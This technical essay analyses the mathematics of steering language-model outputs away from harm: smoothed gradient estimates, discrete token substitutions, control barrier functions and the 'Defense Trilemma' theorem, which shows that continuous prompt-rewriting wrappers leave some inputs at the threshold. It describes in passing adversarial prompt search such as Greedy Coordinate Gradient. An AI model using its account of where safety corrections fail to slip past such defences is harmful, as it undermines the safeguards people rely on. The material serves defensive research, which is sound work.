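The discrepancy comes from the few copies that cross the boundary. When x moves by a tiny amount h, the fraction of copies that cross is roughly hφ(x/σ)/σ, and the verdict on each changes by a full unit. The average therefore changes by that same fraction, and dividing by h gives the correct slope. But no copy's own gradient includes this jump. A Lipschitz function has no such discrepancy, because the move changes each copy's score by at most an amount proportional to h.

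In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in robotics. Their simulators calculate the outcome of a robot's actions and can also return the gradient of the resulting cost. The task is to choose actions, or a controller, with a low average cost when Gaussian noise disturbs the actions. Contact between objects creates jumps, as when a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. They proved that the value-only estimate is correct on average even when the costs or the physics jump. Their proof for averaged gradients requires the physics to be locally Lipschitz and the cost to be continuously differentiable.

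Replacing a jump with a steep continuous ramp makes the averaged gradient correct in theory, but it can still fail with a realistic number of samples. For example, if the ramp is 0.001 wide and centred on the boundary, the state is at its midpoint, and σ = 0.1, the slope of the average is about 4. Only about four noisy copies in 1,000 land on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000, and the rest have a slope of zero. In a batch of 100 copies, there is a 67% chance that none lands on the ramp. The estimate and its sample variance are then both exactly zero, so the variance doesn't reveal the error. If exactly one copy lands there, the estimate is 10. Suh and colleagues call this failure "empirical bias". From the same 100 copies, the value-only method gives about 4 with a standard error of 0.6.

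In their ball-and-wall experiment, averaged gradients stalled on a flat region, while value-only estimates found the best throw. In another task, where a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible, averaged gradients pushed the solution across a jump in the cost, and it did not recover. A 21-parameter controller trained with averaged gradients to return balls with a paddle still missed many of them. Steep slopes also caused problems, even without a jump. When one block pushed another through a simulated spring, averaged gradients did better than value-only estimates with a soft spring but worse with a stiff one, because the steeper slopes increased their variance.

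Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the bias near collisions. They also tested standard simulated robots, making contacts 10 times stiffer for one and 50 times stiffer for another. Variance mattered more than bias in these robot tasks, where the best method weighted the two estimates by their variance at each time step and did not check for jumps.

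The mathematics applies unchanged to harm scores because it depends only on the function and the noise, but the performance results may not be assumed to carry over. A simulator can pass through many collisions in one run, whereas a neural harm classifier is usually continuous and a steering step evaluates it once. The bias matters for steering where a verdict, a fixed rule or a choice of words comes between the state and the score, or where the classifier is very steep. As a useful diagnostic, Onoda and colleagues check whether the function's values vary widely across the noisy copies while its gradients barely vary. If so, a jump or steep region is probably nearby, and their method discards the gradients.

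### What value-only estimates cost

Value-only estimates are robust but have higher variance. For a single decision, Suh and colleagues bound the variance by B²n/(Nσ²), where B is the largest possible absolute score, n the number of coordinates, N the number of noise vectors and σ the noise width. The bound does not depend on the score's steepness, but it grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, and halving the noise width quadruples it.

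Subtracting f(x) from every sampled value leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged, because the noise has mean zero, and usually reduces its variance. Another remedy in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) is antithetic sampling, which pairs each noise vector with its negative. Without such a correction, if f is 1 at every noisy copy in a flat harmful region, the estimate is the average noise vector divided by σ², which points in a random direction. Subtracting f(x) makes the estimate zero, which is the correct value.

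Saglam and Kalogerias use the subtracted form, with the prompt's embeddings as x and the moderation score of the model's answer as f. Their theory assumes that f is Lipschitz, which they acknowledge nobody can verify by querying it. If the model always chose its most probable token, the assumption would fail wherever the answer changed to one with a different score. They sampled at a low temperature instead, which makes the average score continuous, though it can be very steep.

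Their success is surprising given how poor the gradient estimates must be. Each estimate is a weighted sum of N noise vectors, so it can capture only the part of the true gradient that lies in their span. In n dimensions, that part accounts for an average fraction N/n of the gradient's squared length. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a 100-token prompt has 409,600 dimensions. With eight noise vectors, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically at most about 0.004, so the two are almost perpendicular.

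Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that these prompts lie near a broad safe region, so a crude direction is enough. This fits their results for Gemma 3 1B, which they think offers a narrower target. On the same 2,000 adversarial prompts, steering cut Gemma's flagged responses from 278 to 59 and those of the other four models to zero. Noise alone was not enough, since RESTA, a defence that adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote, left 199 of Llama's 218 flagged responses. None of their three baselines kept the lowest-scoring of the eight noisy prompts. That comparison would be more informative because it would separate the benefit of the estimated direction from that of trying several prompts.

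They also tried reversing the method to make answers more harmful, but this failed because ordinary answers already scored so low that the differences between noisy copies were mostly estimation noise. A value-only method gets little usable signal in a flat region like this, since the noise added to the copies is too small to reach the few harmful regions.

Random sampling of words also adds scatter. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) applied the same method to models without safety training. GPT-2 Large was tested on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and the share of prompts for which at least one of three completions was toxic fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. Those runs used a temperature of 0.1, at which repeated answers vary little. The method still worked at 1.0, but it needed extra completions to average out the randomness.

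### A change of word is a finite step

Text raises a further difficulty when a method has to change actual words. A gradient describes the effect of very small moves, and there is nothing between one word and the next. Replacing word a with word b moves the embedding from e_a to e_b all at once. The usual estimate of the effect comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method for finding influential word substitutions, which *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) adapts to degrade the training of models that copy another model's reasoning:

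change in score ≈ (e_b − e_a)·∇s(e_a)

This assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from one word to the other, which can be badly wrong for the harm score p = 1/(1 + e^(−50x)). Suppose a substitution moves x from 0.2 to −0.3. The slope at 0.2 is about 0.002, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.001, but the score falls by almost 1. If a substitution starts at the boundary and moves x by −0.5, the formula predicts a fall of 6.25, although the score can fall by only 0.5.

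Where the score is smooth, the error in a gradient-based estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) shows this for methods that use gradients to measure a word's influence on a model's output. Estimates are therefore more reliable for nearby words, and *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make models malfunction, considers only those.

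The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) calls the expansion behind such estimates "technically invalid" in discrete spaces. This is a fair warning that the estimates come with no guarantee of accuracy. A network that takes embeddings as input does have a gradient between words, but ordinary training evaluates the network only at the embeddings of real words, so it doesn't directly constrain the gradient between them.

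Search methods can use the gradient to choose which token replacements to test, without relying on it to predict their effect. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method, samples replacements from the tokens that the gradient ranks highest, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used this method to search for prompts that strongly activate chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B. Its success depended heavily on the starting prompt, and prompts optimised in parallel often ended with very different scores. Their own method finds starting prompts without gradients, then takes half its substitutions from the gradient's top 512 tokens and half from words to which the language model assigns high probability. They measured feature activations rather than harm, so a search on a harm score could behave differently.

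Gradient-based estimates can stay accurate even over large moves. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), estimates of what happens when one whole hidden state replaces another were off by a median of only 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. They were less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final logits through a tanh function that flattens at large values. Accuracy depends on how much the slope changes along the way, and these results suggest that it can change little between hidden states.

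Saglam and Kalogerias avoid the problem by steering the embeddings without converting them back into words. Rounding to the nearest words would undo their steering because, with around 100,000 words spread through a space of more than 1,000 dimensions, the region closest to each word is large compared with a steering step.

Methods that must output discrete tokens can sample whole candidates instead. In *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered diffusion models that build DNA, proteins and molecules by filling in masked tokens. They predicted the reward of an unfinished DNA sequence in two ways. Scoring a probability-weighted blend of the possible tokens left a persistent error, whereas averaging the scores of sampled complete sequences became more accurate as the number of samples rose from 5 to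 50. Dathathri and colleagues used a similar blend of word embeddings to steer GPT-2.

Differentiating through the diffusion model was also unstable. In Dou and colleagues' DNA model, the output was 10,000 to 100,000 times more sensitive to some directions of input change than to others. They skipped the derivative through the diffusion model and adjusted the logits of the predicted tokens directly. For rewards with no gradient, they weighted the sampled sequences by their rewards, much as Gaussian smoothing weights noise vectors by the score.

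## Corrections that switch on at the safety threshold

Many steering methods correct a state only when its harm score reaches a threshold. Even if the score is smooth, the correction jumps from zero to full strength at the decision boundary.

In a one-dimensional example, a state x is unsafe when it is positive. Without steering, it drifts towards harm at a velocity of +1. When x > 0, the method adds a correction of −2, so the state moves at −1. With time steps of 0.1, a state starting at −0.25 moves to −0.15, −0.05 and 0.05, and then alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 for as long as the method runs. Control engineers call this chattering.

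Here, the state ends up unsafe at every other step. A correction of −5 would reduce that to one step in five, but the state would still reach 0.05 each time, because the drift alone determines how far it gets before the correction switches on. Shorter time steps would shrink the overshoot, but a language model's hidden state changes once per token, so the designer can't shorten them. Switching the correction on early, at x > −0.1, keeps the state from passing 0 but also changes some states that were safe.

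### Filippov solutions

As the time step shrinks to zero, the zigzag flattens until the state rests at x = 0. An ordinary differential equation can't describe this. At x = 0 the rule gives a velocity of +1, so the state should move right, but at every positive x it moves left. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (Cortés, 2009) uses this system to show that a discontinuous rule may have no classical solution.

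Filippov solutions avoid this problem by replacing the single velocity at each point with a set containing the limits of the velocities at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. The Clarke generalised gradient treats slopes at a kink in the same way. At x = 0 the set runs from −1 to 1, and a Filippov solution may use any velocity in it. A state starting at −0.25 therefore reaches 0 after 0.25 time units and stays there with a velocity of 0.

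That zero velocity is an equal mixture of +1 and −1, which matches the correction being on half of the time. With the stronger correction, the balance is 1 − 5λ = 0, so it is on for a fraction λ = 0.2 of the time. The solution is the same whether the program tests x > 0 or x ≥ 0, because the set depends only on velocities around the boundary.

When the state has more than one coordinate, the opposing velocities cancel only in the direction across the boundary, so the state can slide along it. Cortés gives the example of a robot in a square room that always moves away from the nearest wall. The robot reaches a diagonal, where the nearest wall changes, and slides along it to the centre. A steered hidden state could similarly slide along the decision boundary, so that its score stays near the threshold while the text continues to change.

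### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function b is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. Given a harm score s and a threshold τ, a natural candidate is b = τ − s. If u is the state's velocity after correction, the barrier condition is

∇b·u + αb ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which b changes, so b may fall no faster than αb. Deep inside the safe set, b is large and the condition permits almost any movement. At the boundary b is zero and may not fall at all. On the unsafe side b is negative, so it has to rise.

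In the example, b = −x, so the condition becomes u ≤ −αx. The permitted velocity closest to the drift is therefore the smaller of 1 and −αx. The table compares this rule, with α = 5, to the on–off correction.

| Step | x with on–off correction | x with barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.038 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.019 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.009 |

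Under the barrier condition, the state starts to slow at x = −0.2 and then halves its distance to the boundary at every step. In continuous time, it would not cross for any α. In discrete time, each step of length Δ multiplies the distance by 1 − αΔ, so the state overshoots if αΔ exceeds 1. This example takes one step per token with Δ = 1, so α could be at most 1.

The smooth approach requires changing the motion of states that are still safe. Tran and colleagues apply the condition to a hidden state only after it has violated the threshold, which leaves safe states unaltered but removes the gradual slowdown.

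### How long the smallest correction is

Usually many velocities satisfy the barrier condition, and a steering method should choose the one that disturbs the model least. Let v be the velocity without steering. If ∇b·v + αb is negative, call its size the shortfall, r. A correction c must then satisfy ∇b·c ≥ r. Since ∇b·c is at most ‖∇b‖‖c‖, the correction's length must be at least r/‖∇b‖. A correction along the gradient achieves this minimum:

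c = r∇b/‖∇b‖²

Over one unit of time, a shortfall of 0.2 requires a move of 0.4 if the gradient's norm is 0.5, but 20 if the norm is 0.01. In flat regions, where ordinary gradient descent barely moves the state, the barrier correction may therefore move it far outside the range of states the classifier was trained on.

The error can be large for the harm score p = σ(50x) from the first section. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, α is 1, and a state is at rest at x = 0.2. With b = 0.5 − p, the shortfall is about 0.5 and the gradient's norm is about 0.0023, so the formula gives a move of about 220. With b = −50x, the negative logit, the shortfall is 10 and the norm is 50, so the move is 0.2, which takes the state exactly to the boundary. Both versions of b classify every state identically.

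A designer can cap the length of the correction, but a capped correction may not satisfy the condition. With a gradient norm of 0.01, a move of length 1 raises b by only about 0.01, a twentieth of the required 0.2. In a steep region, the formula can make the correction too short. A norm of 50 gives a move of 0.004, which is enough only if the score stays that steep over the whole distance.

In robotics, the correction can become too long even when the score isn't flat, because motors can push the state in only some directions and the correction's length depends on the part of the gradient along those directions. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) gives two examples in which this part shrinks to zero at a point on the boundary. In the first, the shortfall shrinks just as fast, so the smallest correction jumps at that point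 but stays bounded. In the second, the controls also weaken near the point, and the smallest correction grows without limit. No bounded controller can keep that system safe, because every safe correction is at least as long as the smallest one. Hidden-state steering avoids this problem if it can move the state in every direction, but it still has to handle flat scores.

### Several active gradients at a kink

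A system with several safety requirements can give each one its own barrier function and define b as their minimum. Then b is non-negative only if all the requirements hold, but it has a kink wherever two of them tie for lowest. Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt (2017), in *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions with Applications to Multi-Robot Systems*, extended barrier functions to such cases, for teams of robots that have to meet several constraints at once. Their condition is that

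g·u + αb ≥ 0

for every vector g in the Clarke generalised gradient. If the velocity also jumps at that point, the inequality must hold for every velocity in the Filippov set too. For a minimum of smooth functions, it is enough to check the gradients of the tied functions, because an inequality that holds for each of them also holds for their averages. Lutkus, Chong and Lindemann (2025), in *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions*, apply this rule to a C-shaped robot, whose distance from an obstacle is a minimum over many pairs of sampled points.

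The harm score x + 3|y| from the section on kinks shows why one gradient isn't enough. With a threshold of 0, b = −x − 3|y|, and the two active gradients at y = 0 are (−1, −3) and (−1, 3). Suppose the state is at rest and the shortfall is 0.2. The smallest correction for the first gradient alone is (−0.02, −0.06), which has a length of only 0.063, but it makes the other function, −x + 3y, fall at a rate of 0.16 instead of rising at 0.2. The smallest correction that makes both functions rise at 0.2 or faster is (−0.2, 0). For a state at rest, the length of the smallest correction is the shortfall divided by the length of the shortest vector in the Clarke set, and no correction works if that vector is zero.

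Automatic differentiation makes this mistake easy because it returns only one gradient at a tie. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, 2026) gives the example of a safe set where both coordinates, x₁ and x₂, must be non-negative, so b = min(x₁, x₂). At the corner (0, 0), automatic differentiation returns the gradient (1, 0). A velocity of (0, −1) satisfies the condition for that gradient but takes the state straight out of the safe set.

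This can happen even if the state doesn't start at the corner. Suppose the state drifts at (−1, −1) and the method enforces only the requirement with the lower value. Close to the corner, the velocity is about (0, −1) when x₁ is lower and (−1, 0) when x₂ is lower. Both velocities move the state towards the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where it chatters. The Filippov velocity at the corner is their average, (−½, −½), so the state slides through the corner and out of the safe set, even though the method follows the correct gradient at every point off the diagonal. It stops only at (−1/α, −1/α), where the corrections are strong enough to balance the drift.

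The remedy is to enforce requirements before they tie. *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, a follow-up by Glotfelter and colleagues, does this by including every function whose value is within a chosen tolerance of b. In a test, five robots had to avoid obstacles and each other while three of them stayed close to one of two leaders, and they met all the constraints throughout the run. Kamaldar proves a similar result using exact gradients, and shows that if satisfying any one of several requirements is enough, so that b is their maximum, the method can enforce just one of them.

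### Verifying barriers made of ReLUs

A ReLU classifier can have too many kinks to list by hand. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds the linear pieces of the network that meet the decision boundary, then checks each piece and the places where pieces join. Every boundary point must have an available control that moves the state into, or along, some linear piece on which b doesn't fall. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for safety, while Glotfelter and colleagues' condition is only sufficient.

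They illustrate the need for it with b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, whose safe set is a diamond. The control u directly changes only x₁, and the state moves according to

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

where a dot denotes a rate of change. The control affects b at every point where b has a gradient, so a check of those points alone would find no problem. But at the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ rises at a rate of 5 whatever the control does. Just to the right of the corner, the barrier condition requires u to be about −5 or lower, and just to the left it requires about 5 or higher. No single control satisfies both, so the state leaves the safe set.

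In *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, Samanipour and Poonawala (2026) build a network that is easier to verify, instead of checking a finished one. They approximate the system's motion with linear pieces and find a barrier by solving a linear program, which is much easier to do reliably than training a neural network. They then check the barrier against the original equations of motion. If the check fails somewhere, they allow for more approximation error there and solve again. They also combine the safe sets from several runs by taking the maximum of their barriers, so the result is never smaller than the largest single set. They tested the method on a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, both with limited force.

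All these guarantees assume that the designer knows how the state moves and how a correction affects it. Physics provides the equations for a pendulum, but a language model's next hidden state depends on a randomly sampled token and on all the layers that process it. Tran and colleagues approximate the motion by the difference between the current hidden state and the previous one, which describes the last step and may be a poor guide to the next. Exact verification of their classifier would therefore apply only to this assumed motion, and could not guarantee that the model's hidden states stay safe.

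### The Defense Trilemma

On–off corrections chatter, while barrier conditions change the motion of safe states. A better correction would leave every safe state unchanged, vary continuously, and always give a safe result. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues proved in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) that no such correction exists if "safe" means strictly below the threshold. Their paper is about wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before a language model sees it, but the theorem also applies to hidden states.

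Let X be the space of inputs, f a continuous harm score on X, and D a continuous map that sends each input to its corrected version. Some inputs score below the threshold τ and some above it. X must be connected, which means that it doesn't split into separate pieces. It must also be Hausdorff, a technical condition that ordinary vector spaces satisfy. The proof is short:

1. D leaves every safe input unchanged. Because D is continuous, it also leaves unchanged any input that is a limit of safe inputs.
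2. In a connected space, a set that is neither empty nor the whole space cannot be both open and closed. The safe set {f < τ} is open, so it isn't closed, and some limit z of safe inputs must lie outside it.
3. Since f is continuous, f(z) can't be above τ, and since z isn't in the safe set, it can't be below τ. So f(z) = τ and D(z) = z, and the corrected input still scores exactly τ.

In the one-dimensional example, if D(x) = x for every negative x, then D(0) = 0 by continuity. A continuous correction that is zero throughout the safe set must start from zero at the boundary.

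Randomizing the correction doesn't avoid the problem if the average corrected score varies continuously with the input and equals f on safe inputs. The average at z is then still τ, so the corrected score there is either always exactly τ or sometimes above it.

### How much the theorem rules out

The basic theorem allows outputs exactly at the threshold, which makes it weaker than it sounds. Suppose the set {f ≤ τ} is closed and convex, and D moves each unsafe state to the nearest point of that set. This projection is continuous, leaves safe states unchanged, and never gives a score above τ. In one dimension it is D(x) = min(x, 0). Projecting onto {f ≤ τ − 0.01} instead, if that set is also convex, keeps scores strictly below τ but slightly moves safe states in a thin band next to the boundary. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold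 is benign.

Continuity is a much more serious restriction than the basic theorem suggests when a classifier's harmful region is surrounded by safe states. Suppose x is unsafe between −1 and 1 and safe elsewhere. A continuous correction D that leaves safe states unchanged has D(−1) = −1 and D(1) = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it must also output every value in between, including 0, in the middle of the unsafe region. The no-retraction theorem from topology extends this result to any number of dimensions when the unsafe region is a ball surrounded by safe states. Moving each state to the nearest safe point therefore requires a jump at the centre, where neighbouring states have to move in opposite directions.

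Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger theorem of their own, which gives conditions under which a whole region stays strictly above the threshold. It uses three numbers:

- G is the slope of the harm score at the fixed boundary point z, in its steepest direction.
- K is the Lipschitz constant of the correction D.
- ℓ is the largest ratio between the change in score that D produces and the distance it moves an input.

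D sends an input at distance d from z to a point at most Kd from z, so it moves the input by at most (K + 1)d and lowers its score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If G > ℓ(K + 1), the score rises in some direction away from z faster than D can lower it, so D leaves a region of positive volume unsafe.

This condition holds only if D moves inputs in directions that barely change their score. A correction along the gradient moves them in the direction that changes the score fastest. Projection in one dimension has ℓ = G and K = 1, so the condition would be G > 2G, which is impossible. More generally, the theorem doesn't apply if ℓ equals the Lipschitz constant of f, because G can't exceed that constant. It is therefore mainly a result about inefficient corrections, and it hardly constrains a well-aimed gradient step.

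The paper's experiments support this reading. Bhatt and colleagues grouped prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo into cells by how indirectly they asked for harmful content and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 scored above the threshold. The team designed a correction that moved the cells but still satisfied the slope condition, because it was almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest descent. The theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did. The team also tried simpler corrections that could move a prompt's cell by a limited number of grid steps. Limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps left 55, 47, 29, 3 and 0 cells unsafe, respectively. These corrections were discontinuous, and nobody checked whether a prompt moved eight cells away would still serve its user's purpose.

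An estimate for Llama-3-8B is less convincing. Bhatt and colleagues considered a hypothetical correction that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, and took G ≈ 5, ℓ ≈ 1 and K = 1. These values satisfy the slope condition, but they can't all be right for a continuous correction of that kind, because moving every prompt to a safe one leaves no unsafe prompts.

The main theorem doesn't cover discontinuous corrections, such as blocklists and hard classifiers, or filters on the model's output. It also fits real prompts poorly, because they are discrete strings of tokens and don't form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem applies. That is correct, but the resulting boundary point may not correspond to any prompt a user could type.

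They also prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't require continuity. If a correction D leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes an unsafe prompt u safe, then D(u) is a safe prompt and D leaves it unchanged. So u and D(u) both end up as D(u), and the model receives the same prompt whichever one the user sent. No published reply to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The finite result is hard to dispute, but it isn't very restrictive, because designers often want to replace many harmful requests with the same harmless one. As Bhatt and colleagues note, any system for detecting or recording attacks therefore has to examine the prompt before the correction changes it.

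## Why an accurate classifier can have wrong gradients

A classifier's gradient can point the wrong way even when the shape of its harm score shows no kinks, jumps or flat regions and its probabilities are almost exactly right. Most of the theory about this problem concerns diffusion models, where a simple formula specifies the correct gradient.

### Diffusion models and the guidance formula

To train a diffusion model, a program adds Gaussian noise z to real pictures. In the version that Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, analyse, a picture x₀ becomes

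x_t = e^(−t)x₀ + σ_t z, with σ_t² = 1 − e^(−2t)

At t = 3, only 5% of the original picture's amplitude is left. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x_t. The program generates a picture by removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. The best possible noise prediction, divided by −σ_t, equals ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the probability density of pictures at noise level t. Researchers call this gradient the score, which is unrelated to a harm score.

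To generate only pictures with a label y, such as "safe", the program needs the score of the conditional density p_t(x|y). Taking logarithms and gradients in Bayes' rule gives

∇log p_t(x|y) = ∇log p_t(x) + ∇log p_t(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. Classifier guidance estimates the second with the gradient of a trained classifier, ∇log p̂_t(y|x).

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained such a classifier on noisy images and shifted the mean of each denoising step by sΣ∇log p̂, where Σ is the step's variance and s is a scale factor. Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1, but designers often choose a larger value, which makes the images more convincing but less varied. The derivation assumes the classifier's gradient barely changes over one step, which is reasonable when the steps are small and the classifier is smooth.

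The guidance error at noise level t is the mean squared difference between the classifier's gradient and the true one:

E‖∇log p_t(y|x) − ∇log p̂_t(y|x)‖²

The average is over noisy pictures whose true label is y. Nobody knows p_t(y|x) for real pictures, so researchers can calculate this error only in artificial examples.

### What the training loss leaves free

The expected cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the true labels, which no classifier can reduce, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. This divergence is the average over inputs x of Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x)/p̂(y|x)], summed over the labels y, and is zero only if the probabilities match. Neither the entropy nor the divergence includes a term for the gradient of the probabilities with respect to x.

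Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out this problem in their work on explaining image classifiers, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A multi-class classifier has one logit per class, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves every probability unchanged. This arbitrary term affects steering on a single raw logit, but it cancels in a log-probability or the difference between two logits. Their second construction affects log-probabilities too. Adding ε sin(mx) to the loss changes its value by at most ε but its slope by as much as mε. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later applied their argument to diffusion models.

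Srinivas and Fleuret also trained networks with similar accuracy but very different gradients. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary network reached 78.0% accuracy, a second network trained with an extra term that rewarded curvature in its logits reached 74.9%, and a third trained with a penalty on large gradients reached 76.6%. They then started from random images and followed each network's logit gradient towards a chosen class. A separate classifier recognised the chosen class in 59% of the ordinary network's images, 16% of the second network's and 80% of the third's. Ordinary training evidently gives fairly useful gradients, but their paper leaves open why.

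### The oscillation counterexample

Let p(x) be the true probability of label y. Sahu and colleagues consider a classifier that multiplies it by a small ripple along the first coordinate, x₁:

p̂(x) = p(x)[1 + δ sin(nx₁)]

The logarithm of p̂ is log p + log(1 + δ sin(nx₁)), so its slope along x₁ is wrong by

nδ cos(nx₁)/(1 + δ sin(nx₁))

The probability changes by at most δp, but the slope changes by about nδ. If δ shrinks while n grows faster, the probabilities become more accurate and the gradients become worse. The theorem built on this example holds for almost any data, as long as p is differentiable and the label isn't always certain.

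Their simulation used points from a 50-dimensional normal distribution, with p = 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x₁). The ripple was applied only where p is below 0.7. For small δ, the average label divergence over these points is about 0.18δ² and the average guidance error is about 0.34n²δ². The results fit these formulas well. With δ = 1/n, increasing n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the divergence from about 2×10⁻³ to 2×10⁻⁷, while the guidance error stayed near 0.343. With δ = 1/√n, the divergence still fell, but the guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300.

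An error of 0.343 is large here. At x₁ = 0, the true slope of log p is 0.6. With δ = 1/n, the ripple adds a slope that swings between about −1 and 1, so the classifier's slope has the wrong sign at roughly 30% of nearby points. With δ = 1/√n and n = 1,000, the added slope swings between about −32 and 32, and the sign is wrong at almost half of them. Testing on labelled examples would hardly help to find the smaller ripple, because at a divergence of 2×10⁻⁷ it would take millions of examples to tell this classifier from a perfect one.

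Sahu and colleagues also compared four ripple amplitudes at roughly equal label divergence. The guidance error was smallest for δ = 1/n² and much larger for the last two amplitudes in the table, which lists how each ripple behaves as n grows.

| Amplitude δ | Slope of ripple, nδ | Curvature of ripple, n²δ | Guidance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1/n | 1 | Falls as 1/n² |
| 1/n | 1 | n | Stays constant |
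| 1/√n | √n | n^1.5 | Grows as n |
| 1/n^0.25 | n^0.75 | n^1.75 | Grows as n^1.5 |

A large guidance error need not ruin the samples. Langevin sampling repeatedly follows the guided score at one noise level and adds fresh noise after each step. If the steps are much shorter than the ripple's wavelength, which is about 0.006 for n = 1,000, it draws from a density proportional to p(x)p̂(y|x), and the ripple changes that product by a factor of at most 1 ± δ. Longer steps follow a slope that holds over only a fraction of the distance moved. Gradient steering without noise can also stop in the first dip. Averaging the classifier over Gaussian noise of width 0.01 would practically remove this ripple, multiplying its amplitude by e^(−50).

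### When accurate probabilities do guarantee accurate gradients

The positive theorem of Sahu and colleagues restricts curvature, and only the first ripple in the table has bounded curvature. They assume that the pictures are bounded, which holds for ordinary pixel values, and that the label has a positive probability P(y). The classifier must be twice continuously differentiable, and the gradient of log p̂ and the sum of its second derivatives must stay within set limits. Noise blurs the true label probability enough to satisfy the same limits. Finally, the gradient and the sum of second derivatives must rarely be large at typical points.

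If the label divergence is at most ε², the guidance error is then at most of order

dε/(σ_t²P(y))

where d is the number of coordinates and logarithmic factors are left out.

We can see where the ε comes from in one dimension. Let u = log p − log p̂, and suppose that |u| ≤ a and |u″| ≤ K everywhere. If u has slope m at some point, the slope needs a distance of at least m/K to fall to zero on either side. Over that distance u changes by at least m²/(2K) on each side, or m²/K in total. But u can't change by more than 2a, so m² ≤ 2aK. A label divergence of ε² typically means that u is of order ε, so the bound on m² is also of order ε. The full proof replaces these maxima with averages and uses integration by parts.

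Sahu and colleagues use an example to show that this rate in ε cannot be improved. The labels are coin flips unrelated to the picture, so the true gradient is zero. The classifier has the logit 2ε sin(x/√ε), whose curvature is never more than 2. Its label divergence is about ε²/4 and its guidance error about ε/2, so reducing the divergence 10,000-fold reduces the guidance error only 100-fold. The example oscillates along only one coordinate, so it does not show whether the factor d is necessary.

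The bound has an unspecified constant, so it describes how the error scales but can't be used to certify a particular classifier. It is also much weaker for rare labels. For a label with a probability of 1%, the theorem applies only when the divergence is below 0.00005, and the bound is then about 100 times as large as for a label that is nearly always present. Guiding towards a common "safe" class avoids most of this problem.

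The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. Nobody adds noise to their hidden states, so the true probability of harm may itself change very sharply between nearby states.

*Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for sufficiently smooth density estimates, the gradient error goes to zero when the density error does. The result gives no rate of convergence, and it requires the true density to stay above a positive minimum.

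Sahu and colleagues tested their theorem on two overlapping 50-dimensional Gaussian clusters. As the training set grew from 200 to 5,000 examples, the label divergence and the guidance error fell together. This was an easy test, because the fitted classifier had the same mathematical form as the true one and couldn't produce small, rapid oscillations.

### Why ReLU classifiers fall outside the theorem

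A ReLU classifier's gradient jumps at each kink, so the classifier has no continuous second derivative and the theorem doesn't apply. Sahu and colleagues add that typical deep networks may also break the theorem's condition on how often the derivatives are large. The theorem could therefore fail to apply to a network made of smooth units too.

But a ReLU classifier can have accurate gradients. Suppose the true logit has curvature of at most K, and a piecewise-linear classifier matches it exactly at kinks spaced a distance h apart. Between kinks, the classifier's value is wrong by at most a = Kh²/8 and its slope by at most Kh/2. The squared slope error is therefore at most 2aK, the same limit as in the smooth case. With K = 1 and h = 0.1, the value is wrong by at most 0.00125 and the slope by at most 0.05.

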